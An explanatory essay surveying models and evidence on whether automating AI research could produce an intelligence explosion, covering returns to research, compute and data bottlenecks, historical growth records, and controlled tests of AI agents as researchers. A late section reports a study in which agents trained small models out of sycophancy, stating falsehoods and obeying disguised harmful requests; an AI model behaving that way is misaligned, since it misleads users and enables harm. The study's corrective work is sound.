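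The 20% applies only if companies have been shortening their training runs all along. Forethought also made a spreadsheet model in which automation arrives while training still takes 100 days. Under one set of assumptions, the model reaches infinity in about 16 months with retraining and five months without it. Starting with a 30-day training run instead reduces the 16 months to about ten. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in less than ten months unless training gets shorter beforehand or companies find large improvements that need no retraining, such as more efficient ways to run existing models.

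Both calculations may be too favourable. The spreadsheet model assumes that companies keep training an existing system, which is easier than starting from scratch. The argument about the sixth doubling assumes that companies can keep cutting training time by splitting the work among more chips, and Forethought accepts that retraining could cause a much longer delay if they cannot. Ord expects training time to reach a minimum eventually. Retraining would then limit how fast progress can get, but a company that had cut a training run from three months to a week would already have removed most of the delay.

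### From algorithms to capability and back

So far, better algorithms have meant more researchers of the same kind. Cunningham and colleagues add AI capability as a separate step. Better algorithms and more training compute make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. To find the strength of the loop, they multiply the elasticities along it. Progress accelerates by itself if

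*r* × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of efficiency)

is above one. A weak link anywhere can therefore stop the acceleration, even if *r* is high.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates for each model from many benchmarks. By their estimate, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If *r* is one, their rough assumption, research effort has to double over those 4.5 points for the loop to sustain itself, which is about 15% more effort per point.

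Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Engineers at the company have estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. Even if all of that gain came over those 16 points, productivity would have risen only 9% per point. Meeting the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is too high. Research also depends on computing power, so it speeds up less than the engineers' work does.

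The 9% is an average over the whole period, though, and the gain per point has probably been rising, so the last few points may have added more than 9% each. The calculation is better evidence that the loop was too weak over the 16 points as a whole than that it is too weak now.

Cunningham and colleagues think that tracking this product and estimating when it might exceed one is arguably the most important measurement to make. Ord disputes how much we can learn from it, because whether growth reaches infinity depends on the returns at every later level of capability, which nobody can measure today. He is right about infinite growth, but the product's present value and recent trend are still useful for judging the weaker claim that years of progress will take months, provided that nobody assumes they will stay the same.

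### Bottlenecks and substitution

The strength of the loop also depends on what happens when one input grows much faster than the others. Suppose research needs thinking and experiments, both matter equally at the start, and doubling both doubles the output. A company then gets 100 times as much thinking from automated researchers but no more computers for experiments. How much its research output grows depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution.

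| How well thinking replaces experiments | Elasticity of substitution | Research output with 100 times the thinking | With 10,000 times the thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Poorly | 0.5 | 1.98 | Just under 2 |
| Fairly well | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Easily | 2 | About 30 | About 2,550 |

In the second row, careful thought saves some experiments, but output can at most double, as with the fast researcher who spends half of each project waiting. Each addition of thinking raises output less than the one before, so the loop eventually fades however high *r* is. In the third row, output has no ceiling, but 1% more thinking brings only 0.5% more research, so progress accelerates only if *r* is above two. Estimates of which row is closest to real AI research are inconclusive.

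Aghion and his co-authors treated research as a set of tasks that machines take over one by one. When the tasks substitute poorly for one another, the essential tasks that are hard to improve limit progress, but this limit rises as machines take over more of the work. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output can at most double if half of research remains out of reach, and can rise up to a hundredfold if only a hundredth does. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if the remaining tasks are automated fast enough. Further automation can ease a bottleneck in human labour, for instance if AI systems at first lack the judgement to choose good research questions. It helps less with a shortage of experimental compute, because AI cannot take over the work of a chip.

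Data could be another bottleneck, since companies have improved models partly by training them on more and better data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data bottlenecks would slow an explosion but not prevent it from accelerating. Companies now improve their data largely by drawing on what human experts know. Once AI surpasses those experts, it will have to produce better examples than any that exist. AI will also invent methods that no textbook or blog post explains, and it may understand these less well than methods people have written about for years.

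Forethought thinks these handicaps slow research by about the same proportion at every stage. If every step takes 50% longer, any step that would have been shorter than the one before it still will be. In the growth equation, such a handicap lowers the constant multiplier and leaves the exponents unchanged. The argument fails if the slowdown grows as AI moves further beyond human knowledge, because that would raise β and lower *r*. Forethought gives reasons to expect the slowdown to shrink instead, such as AI getting better at learning from few examples, but nobody has yet observed the later stages.

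Training compute may be a more serious limit. Some methods work well only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only if there is enough training compute to use them. A company with 100 units of compute gains nothing from raising its algorithms above level 100 until it buys more chips. Forethought concedes that if algorithms would improve half as fast with training compute held constant, *r* would also be half as large. An *r* of 1.2, for example, would become 0.6. Forethought says this reduction "could very plausibly block" an explosion.

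On the other hand, researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected the runs to keep growing. If the supply of chips were fixed, they would have reason to look for methods that work on a small scale. So the problem is probably smaller than past dependence on scale suggests, though nobody knows by how much.

### Growth spurts and narrow acceleration

AI may also help with only some parts of AI development. Suppose training a model has two stages, each using half of the compute, and AI can improve only the second. If it makes that stage 100 times as efficient, the total compute falls from 100 units to 50.5. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. Progress accelerates while the second stage still uses a large share of the compute, then stalls when the first uses nearly all of it. Some methods can also produce only limited gains. If the code that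 controls the chips uses half of their capacity, perfect code can only double their output.

Such spurts are most likely where a quick test shows whether an idea works, as with code that runs models more efficiently. Testing a new network design takes much longer. A company could therefore see several months of real acceleration and be wrong to expect it to continue.

Even a lasting acceleration might be narrow. The loop needs AI that gets better at improving algorithms, but this skill may not help much in medicine, management or law. Cunningham and colleagues model narrow and broad capability separately, and broad capability has no effect on whether the loop accelerates. AI research could then speed up every year while each gain in efficiency added less and less to what AI can do in other fields. Ord gives an example of how a narrow measure could mislead. The average time a system works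 between mistakes becomes infinite when it stops making mistakes on a particular set of tasks, even if it cannot do anything else.

Forethought replies that learning methods transfer between fields much better than trained networks do. A network trained to play chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned both games with the same method. Engineers developed the transformer, which underlies today's language models, to process text, but it also works for images and robot control. If automated researchers found a way for AI to learn from as few examples as people need, companies could apply it to other jobs. Forethought suggests that 1,000 people in each occupation could record their work for four months, which would give AI over 300 years of experience per occupation.

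The examples support part of this reply by showing that a method can work in a new field once someone has supplied the data and a way to tell good results from bad. In chess and Go, the rules supply both. It may take years to learn whether a manager's decision was right, and 300 years of recordings would not shorten that wait. Forethought also accepts that companies may refuse to share their data, though it expects competition to weaken their resistance. Narrow acceleration therefore looks easier to achieve than broad acceleration, and might precede it by a year or much longer.

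### The slower loop through revenue and chips

All these models hold computing power fixed, but better AI also earns money that companies can spend on more chips and data. With these revenue loops included, progress accelerates if the combined strength of all the loops exceeds one. If the loop through algorithms had a strength of 0.7 and the loops through revenue added 0.4, each would fade on its own but together they would accelerate. The acceleration would depend on growing computing power, so it would not be self-sustaining in the strict sense, but AI revenue would pay for that growth. Cunningham and colleagues note that the revenue loop can work for a single company whose revenue rises, even if AI has little effect on the wider economy. They consider it obvious that this is already happening.

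Davidson and colleagues extend the idea to the whole economy, where research in one industry also makes research in others more productive. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, they automate all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Infinite growth is no more credible here than in the smaller model, but the 5% figure suggests that a little automation elsewhere could make up for a software loop that is too weak by itself.

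The economists Trammell and Korinek reviewed models of an economy in which AI can do essentially all work. They found that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research, because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it on its own.

The loops through production and revenue take longer than the one through algorithms because they depend on sales, investment and construction. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that loops other than the one through algorithms might take five to 20 years to transform the world, instead of a few months.

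## What past research and past growth show about diminishing returns

The growth equation doesn't specify the value of *r*, so economists estimate it by comparing how much a technology improved with how much effort went into improving it. The records for AI software cover little more than a decade. The longest record of this kind is about people and covers a million years.

### When more people meant faster growth

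In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer compared the world's population with its growth rate and found, in Ord's summary, that the growth rate was roughly proportional to the population. In Kremer's figures, the population was about 170 million in AD 1 and grew by about 0.06% a year. In 1900 it was 1.6 billion and grew by about 0.55% a year, so both the population and its growth rate were nearly ten times higher.

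Kremer explained this with a loop that resembles I. J. Good's. Each person has a small chance of thinking of something useful, such as a better plough, and everyone else can copy it, so a larger population has more ideas. For most of history, better methods produced more food, which supported more people instead of making each person richer. If the growth rate is proportional to the population, each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in Ray Solomonoff's toy model, and the population becomes infinite in a finite time.

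He also used a natural experiment. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. By 1500, the larger the region, the more advanced its technology. The Old World was ahead, the Americas had farming and cities, and mainland Australia had neither. Tasmanians had fewer tools than mainland Australians, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. The comparison covers only five regions, which also differed in their crops, animals and climate, but it doesn't depend on guesses about prehistoric population sizes.

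In a 2000 paper, Robin Hanson fitted estimates of world output over two million years with a series of steady growth modes, rather than a smooth curve like Kremer's. Output doubled every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting and every 909 years under farming. It would double every 6.3 years in a fully industrial world, which ours is not yet. Growth in each mode was more than a hundred times as fast as in the one before. Another jump of that kind would cut the doubling time to between nine and 16 days. Hanson claimed only that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a jump within a century, and two earlier jumps can't support a much stronger claim.

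In 2020 David Roodman, an economist then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, fitted the smooth curve, with random shocks added, to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. The median date at which output became infinite was 2047. He didn't believe output would actually become infinite, and he noted that growth in recent decades had been slower than his fitted curve implied.

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher in Oxford, argued the same year that there is little evidence for these curves. The early population figures are guesses, because most people then were never counted, and a growth rate calculated from two guesses is less reliable than either of them. The better figures, for recent centuries, contain one great speedup, the Industrial Revolution, which could be part of a smooth curve, a jump between two modes of growth or a one-time event. Even Kremer's figures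 fit his rule badly over some long periods, such as AD 200 to 600, when they show the population barely growing.

The curve also doesn't fit the period with the best data. World population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%, although there are more people than ever. Output growth has slowed as well. The usual explanation is that richer people chose to have fewer children, so extra output stopped leading to extra people. If that is right, the slowdown is not evidence that ideas ran out. With automated research, progress would again increase the number of researchers, because better algorithms would mean more of them.

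The long record gives some support to the idea that growth can accelerate when more people produce more ideas and those ideas support more people. It is a weak guide to artificial researchers, because a larger population also did more experiments. Ten times as many farmers tried new methods in ten times as many fields, whereas a million automated researchers on a fixed stock of chips would add only thinking. Kremer's comparison also can't show what faster thought would achieve, since people thought no faster in 1900 than in AD 1.

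### Chips, crops and the rising price of an idea

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, measures research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the research effort behind it. Effort is research spending divided by the pay of skilled workers, which gives a rough count of researchers. In the American economy as a whole, effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed, and research productivity has fallen by about 5% a year. The paper found similar declines in research productivity for crop yields and medicine. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Washington think tank EIG, uses a simpler indicator, the share of inventors in the American workforce. That share more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, but productivity growth still lagged.

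The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The research effort behind each doubling rose about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and David Thorstad used this as evidence against Nick Bostrom's growth model. An article in the magazine Asterisk disputes the general conclusion but calls the chip figures perhaps the paper's most compelling evidence.

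Yet the same figures give a very high *r*, about five. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of the transistor count. If chips had been doing the research themselves, and twice the transistors had meant twice the researchers, the workforce would have doubled about 21 times. Four doublings were enough to keep up the pace, so progress would have accelerated enormously.

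Falling research productivity shows only that β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is above zero. An explosion requires β to be smaller than λ, the exponent on research labour, so each researcher can become less productive every year while overall progress speeds up.

The result for the whole economy is much less favourable. Bloom and his co-authors put β there at about three, which makes *r* about a third if λ is one. The figure for chips makes the loop look stronger than it is, because a chip with twice the transistors doesn't do twice a researcher's work, and because a count of researchers leaves out chip makers' growing spending on factories.

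Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* draws on evidence of this kind. It estimates that progress would more likely than not accelerate if AI automated all software research, or both software research and chip design, and would very likely accelerate eventually if AI also automated chip production. The figures for chips are most relevant to the feedback loops that include chip design or production. Researchers studying a loop through software alone need to look at past progress in AI software.

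### How quickly AI methods have improved

In an early estimate from 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that matching AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took 44 times less computing power by 2019, equivalent to halving every 16 months.

Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI did the same for language models in 2024. They collected more than 200 test results from models released between 2012 and 2023, and fitted a formula in which a model's accuracy at predicting text depends on its size, the amount of text it learned from and the year. The compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months, so efficiency rose nearly threefold a year. This estimate was very uncertain, as halving times from five to 14 months also fitted the data.

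That method treats any improvement that extra compute doesn't explain as algorithmic progress, and assumes that a better algorithm helps small and large models equally. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed the period's main inventions one at a time from small models and measured how much efficiency each had added. Earlier work implied that efficiency rose by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. The inventions they tested accounted for a factor of less than ten, and they estimated that all the others contributed another factor of less than ten.

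They found most of the missing gain by training models of several sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older kind of network it replaced, grew with the size of the training run. The change helped small models little, but at the scale of the leading models it helped more than everything else combined. Cunningham and colleagues report that efficiency in the main stage of training rose about 1.5-fold a year for small runs and 2.5-fold for the largest. So part of what looks like progress in methods comes from building bigger models, and that part would shrink if the supply of chips stopped growing.

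Other estimates are higher because they cover the entire process of building a model. This includes the later stages of training, in which companies have recently improved models by having them practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and colleagues put the gain from the entire process at 3.5-fold a year, and in 2026 Ho put it at tenfold.

These differences greatly affect *r*, which also depends on how fast research effort has grown. Cunningham and colleagues assume that effort has tripled each year, because the leading companies' staff has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. The table applies that assumption to each estimate.

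| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Gain in efficiency per year | *r* if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small training runs | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest training runs | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, entire process | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Ho (2026), entire process | 10-fold | 2.1 |

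At an *r* of 0.4, progress would slow quickly after full automation, while at 2.1 it would keep accelerating. The 2.1 estimate in the last row is probably too high. If progress has recently sped up to tenfold a year, that may be partly because research effort has grown faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort grew fivefold a year instead of threefold, the estimate would fall from 2.1 to 1.4.

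### Direct estimates of *r*

In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho surveyed methods for estimating *r* and tried them on several kinds of software. They estimated it at about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program whose volunteer developers keep unusually full records of the changes they test. Their estimates for other software ranged from around one to more than three, with wide margins of error. By these estimates, under full automation, progress would have slowed in chess programming and accelerated in some of the other cases.

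Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded from such evidence that the feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. The Forethought study of an explosion's possible speed and size used a median *r* of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which spans all three regimes.

The most favourable figures come from a 2025 analysis by Ho and Whitfill. According to Chan and colleagues, the analysis used historical data from three subfields of AI and got central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed at such levels and nothing else ran short, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A tenfold speedup would take about three and a half years if *r* were 1.2, as in the earlier example of accelerating progress, but only about one year if it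 were 1.9.

In all these estimates, it is hard to tell what caused the progress. Researchers and experimental compute grew together for years, so a study that compares progress with the number of researchers alone credits them with gains that came from compute. If efficiency triples in a year in which staff doubles, attributing all the progress to staff gives an *r* of 1.6. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up only about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If staff also has a weight of about one-third in research input, and compute has the rest, *r* comes out near one. Adding researchers without adding compute would then bring only about a third of that return, well short of what an explosion needs.

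*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, an essay on the economist Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, describes findings by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of it has cost more than the last, and their model suggests that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. They think this makes an explosion less likely. It does, compared with a world in which ideas stay equally easy to find, but ideas also became harder to find in the chip industry, where *r* was still about five.

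### Whether thought has replaced experiments

The credit problem would matter less if extra thinking could make up for missing experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well one replaces the other, using estimates of staff, pay and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024.

They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily computing and researchers' thinking can replace each other, from how strongly companies responded to changes in prices. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the two can replace each other, a company should respond by using far more computing per researcher. If research needs them in fixed proportions, the company should keep the proportions about the same whatever the prices.

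Whitfill and Wu ran this calculation in two ways and got opposite answers. When they counted computing power in the ordinary way, the elasticity was about 2.6, which means thinking can easily replace experiments and a shortage of chips would not stop an explosion. They then measured computing power relative to the largest training runs of the day, on the theory that useful experiments must grow along with the models. The elasticity dropped to about zero, which means extra thinking would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

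The answers differ because the largest training runs have grown so fast, by a factor of four to five a year since 2010. If a company's computing power grows 3.3-fold in a year while its staff grows 2.5-fold and its largest training run 4.5-fold, it ends the year with about a third more computing power per researcher. That suggests a shift from people to machines, but the company can run about 70% fewer full-size experiments per researcher.

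Which calculation is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, and the data on the four companies are not enough to determine that. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Whitfill has also explained that the analysis is about what would happen once an AI can fully replace human researchers. An AI that chose experiments much better than people do could need fewer of them, and we could not learn this from records of human researchers.

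Better data would not be hard to collect. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice both. A more expensive version would randomly vary how many researchers and how much compute each team gets.

### How far the present loop falls short

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues used estimates like these to calculate the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration as a 15% rise in research productivity for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They take *r* to be one because efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. To estimate how efficiency affects capability, they use the past relationship between training compute and the index, and assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

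Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 should have made Anthropic's research about 15% more productive. The engineers' fourfold estimate implies an average gain of 9% per point, which is about 60% of the gain required.

In July, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI systems, published a note by two of the economists about an earlier version of this work. They called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Small changes to the inputs can change the conclusion. With the tenfold estimate of algorithmic progress and no change in research effort, the threshold drops to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. With the 2.5-fold estimate, it rises to about 18%.

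The 9% is an average, and the gain per point may also have risen steeply. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. If one of the two doublings in the fourfold gain came with the last four of the 16 points, each of those four added about 19%. That is above the threshold, though the fourfold figure is probably too high.

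Their paper also makes possible a check that doesn't need a survey. If companies spend their research money sensibly, an input's share of the spending shows how much 1% more of that input would add to research. For automated researchers, the relevant spending is the cost of running them. Older estimates of how far a better model can replace more copies of a worse one imply that each extra point is equivalent to 15 to 30% more copies. Even at 30%, a point would raise research by 15% only if about half of all research spending went on running AI researchers. At 15%, practically all of it would have to. Nobody outside the companies knows the present share, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with the shares for staff and experiments. This check gives more reason for scepticism than the survey does, and the share is worth watching closely.

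In a guest post on Noahpinion in September 2026, the technology writer and novelist Ramez Naam used his own model to argue that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. That is a larger shortfall than the factor of about 1.7 implied by Cunningham and colleagues' figures.

Much of this gap could come from different assumptions about how much AI helps researchers now. In a METR survey from early 2026, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If those figures replace the engineers' fourfold gain in Cunningham and colleagues' formula, the loop is about four to seven times too weak, which overlaps with Naam's range. Naam bases his view of how much AI helps now partly on OpenAI's records of research tasks, in which models accomplish much less without human help than benchmark results suggest.

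Cunningham and colleagues also differ from Naam on what automation would change. In their account, the gain per point rises as AI takes over more of the research, so today's shortfall could close within a few model generations. Naam expects diminishing returns at every stage, even after AI does all the research and coding. He thinks a runaway would probably need a conceptual breakthrough, though he still expects AI to progress very fast compared with nearly any other technology.

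Naam's October follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, examines the assumption that more copies mean more research. He thinks experiments with groups of AI agents suggest that extra agents solve many problems sooner but add little on the hardest ones, where the gains may stop altogether. If so, λ would be far lower for copies of an AI system than for the human researchers whose records produced the estimates of *r*. He accepts that there are few such experiments, and they involve today's models. Many improvements in AI also come from trying a large number of fairly easy ideas, work that many agents can share. For that kind of research, the limit may again be the computers used to test the ideas.

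## Controlled tests of AI systems as AI researchers

The strength of the loop depends on how much AI systems now add to research, and many estimates of this come from people's impressions of their own work. A controlled test fixes the task and the comparison beforehand. METR ran an early one with software developers in 2025.

### Developers with and without AI

METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects. They listed 246 tasks they already planned to do, such as fixing bugs, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools for each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39% longer (METR, 2026). Yet the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster.

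The slowdown result is now dated, since it comes from experts who used the tools of early 2025 on code they already knew very well. Their mistaken belief about their own speed is still a reason to be careful with surveys in which people estimate their speedup.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial needed about 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones about 4% less. Both margins of error include zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

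By February 2026 METR no longer trusted the experiment to measure the effect of AI, because many developers did not want to do half their work without it. Some refused to take part, though a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may have contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks from the experiment. One developer said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand.

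A few missing tasks of that kind can hide most of the effect. Suppose AI makes no difference to nine tasks of ten hours each, but cuts a tenth task from 20 hours to two. The measured time saving is 16% if the developer submits all ten tasks, but zero if the developer leaves out the tenth. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, which made the hours they recorded for each task unreliable.

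METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low and that AI was likely speeding these developers up by early 2026, but it calls the data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup. It could instead assign each developer to work with or without AI on all tasks, but then even more of the keenest users would probably decline to take part. Both trials also studied ordinary software work with a person in charge, so they provide little evidence of what an AI system can do as a researcher.

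### Making training code faster

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The new version has to pass the same correctness checks as the old one. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

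This task suits AI models because a computer evaluates every result, as with AlphaEvolve. The model changes the code, runs it, checks how long it took and keeps the changes that made it faster. A bad idea wastes only a short run, and the model can try many more ideas in a day than a person can. It doesn't have to decide what is worth improving or whether a result is interesting. Models also practice this kind of work a lot during training.

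Mythos Preview's 52-fold gain, compared with the fourfold gain a person achieves in a working day, does not show that the model is 13 times as good as a researcher. A person with a month would get further, and a 52-fold gain is possible only if the original code was very inefficient.

METR tested six AI models on a task from which people had already removed most of the inefficiency. The task was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had set 82 successive records, cutting the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR started the models from the 78th record and let them spend up to $10,000 per run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. GPT-5.5 achieved a real improvement of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 about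 1.5%.

By METR's rough estimate, people need about 16 hours for each 1%, so the best model did the equivalent of three days' work. The contest's organiser thought that about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, though many were not very original.

An automatic score lets a machine make progress by itself, but large gains also require a starting point with easy improvements left. AI companies have already worked hard to make their training code efficient, so the speedrun is probably a better guide than Anthropic's task to how much a model can improve that code.

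### Longer tasks

METR's best-known measure of an AI model's ability is its 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes about half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks in software and research. Skilled people also attempted these tasks so that METR could estimate how long each one takes a person. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours, or that it can do everything a person can do in two hours.

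To calculate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can do and harder ones that it cannot, and by early 2026 it was running out of harder ones. It estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, but the margin of error ran from five to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even an enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours.

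On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), based on a set of tasks that includes much longer ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The earlier 16-hour ceiling was therefore a limit of the old tasks.

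Lee also raises a problem that longer tasks alone do not solve. In real work, including much research, it may be unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree about whether it was done well, unlike in most benchmarks.

### Two unpublished papers

Researchers have tested AI on open-ended research by submitting AI-written papers to conferences, but reviewing is too inconsistent for acceptance to prove much. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same submissions and found that a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A company can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that were accepted.

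In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet published, so the agents could not look up the findings. Researchers from the original teams, who had spent months on the same questions, graded what the agents wrote.

The first question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The second was how to detect when new data differ from what a model for tabular data would predict. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for running the model, additional credit for experiments, its own computer and web access. Each could delegate work to other agents and send drafts to several AI reviewers. The people running the test intervened to fix a software fault, extend the deadline from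 five days to six, and ask for more readable papers.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Of the 11 collaborators who had predicted how the engineering would go, nine had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The literature reviews impressed the graders, who also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and even similar to their own early ideas.

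The graders still rejected both papers. On a scale from one to six, the paper on personas got a two and the paper on tables got a one. The graders criticised the choice of data and experiments, conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, and writing so dense that they could hardly tell what mattered.

Most of the trouble came from how the agents changed direction. They gave up ambitious ideas after tests too small to settle anything, then stayed with weaker ones however badly the work went. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. With 110 hours left, it wrote a paper arguing that no such method could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

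The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but mixed the fatal ones with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. They also lost track of their instructions, and NeurIPS would have rejected both papers without review for exceeding the page limit.

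Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second test with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software. This agent found a realistic dataset, which the first agent had mostly done without, but it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days. Its experiments were again too small, and its paper contributed nothing new. The failures therefore don't seem specific to one model or one piece of software.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. The agents had to produce a paper, which may have pushed them towards writing up a negative result. Anthropic had deliberately limited the ability of Fable 5, its strongest model, to do advanced AI research, so Kirgis and colleagues could not test it. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They disclose this and have released the reviews and much of the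 record so that others can check their interpretation.

A more serious gap is that the test had no human comparison over the same six days. The original researchers worked for months and used far more computing power. The agents fell well short of a good finished paper, but a capable researcher with six days might have too. That researcher probably would not have stopped early with half the money left, though, or mistaken a few failed attempts for a proof.

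### Research with a score attached

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported much better results with the same model. In this study from Anthropic and UC Berkeley, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including agreeing with users' mistakes, stating things the model has reason to think false, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Researchers already had benchmarks for each.

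Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier work and the other agents' results, chose a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing how it performed. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and began again. The score was the share of the gap between the model's original and perfect behaviour that the method closed, averaged over three to five benchmarks so that no progress on any one of them made the total zero. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

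For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety research proposed methods for seven of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On all ten problems, the agents' top method also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people submitted an idea and could not revise it after a test. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so it overstates how good that method is. If chance typically moved each score by three points, the best of 150 equally good methods would score about eight points above its true level. The results on the unseen benchmark show that the methods work, but not how large their lead over people would be in a fair contest.

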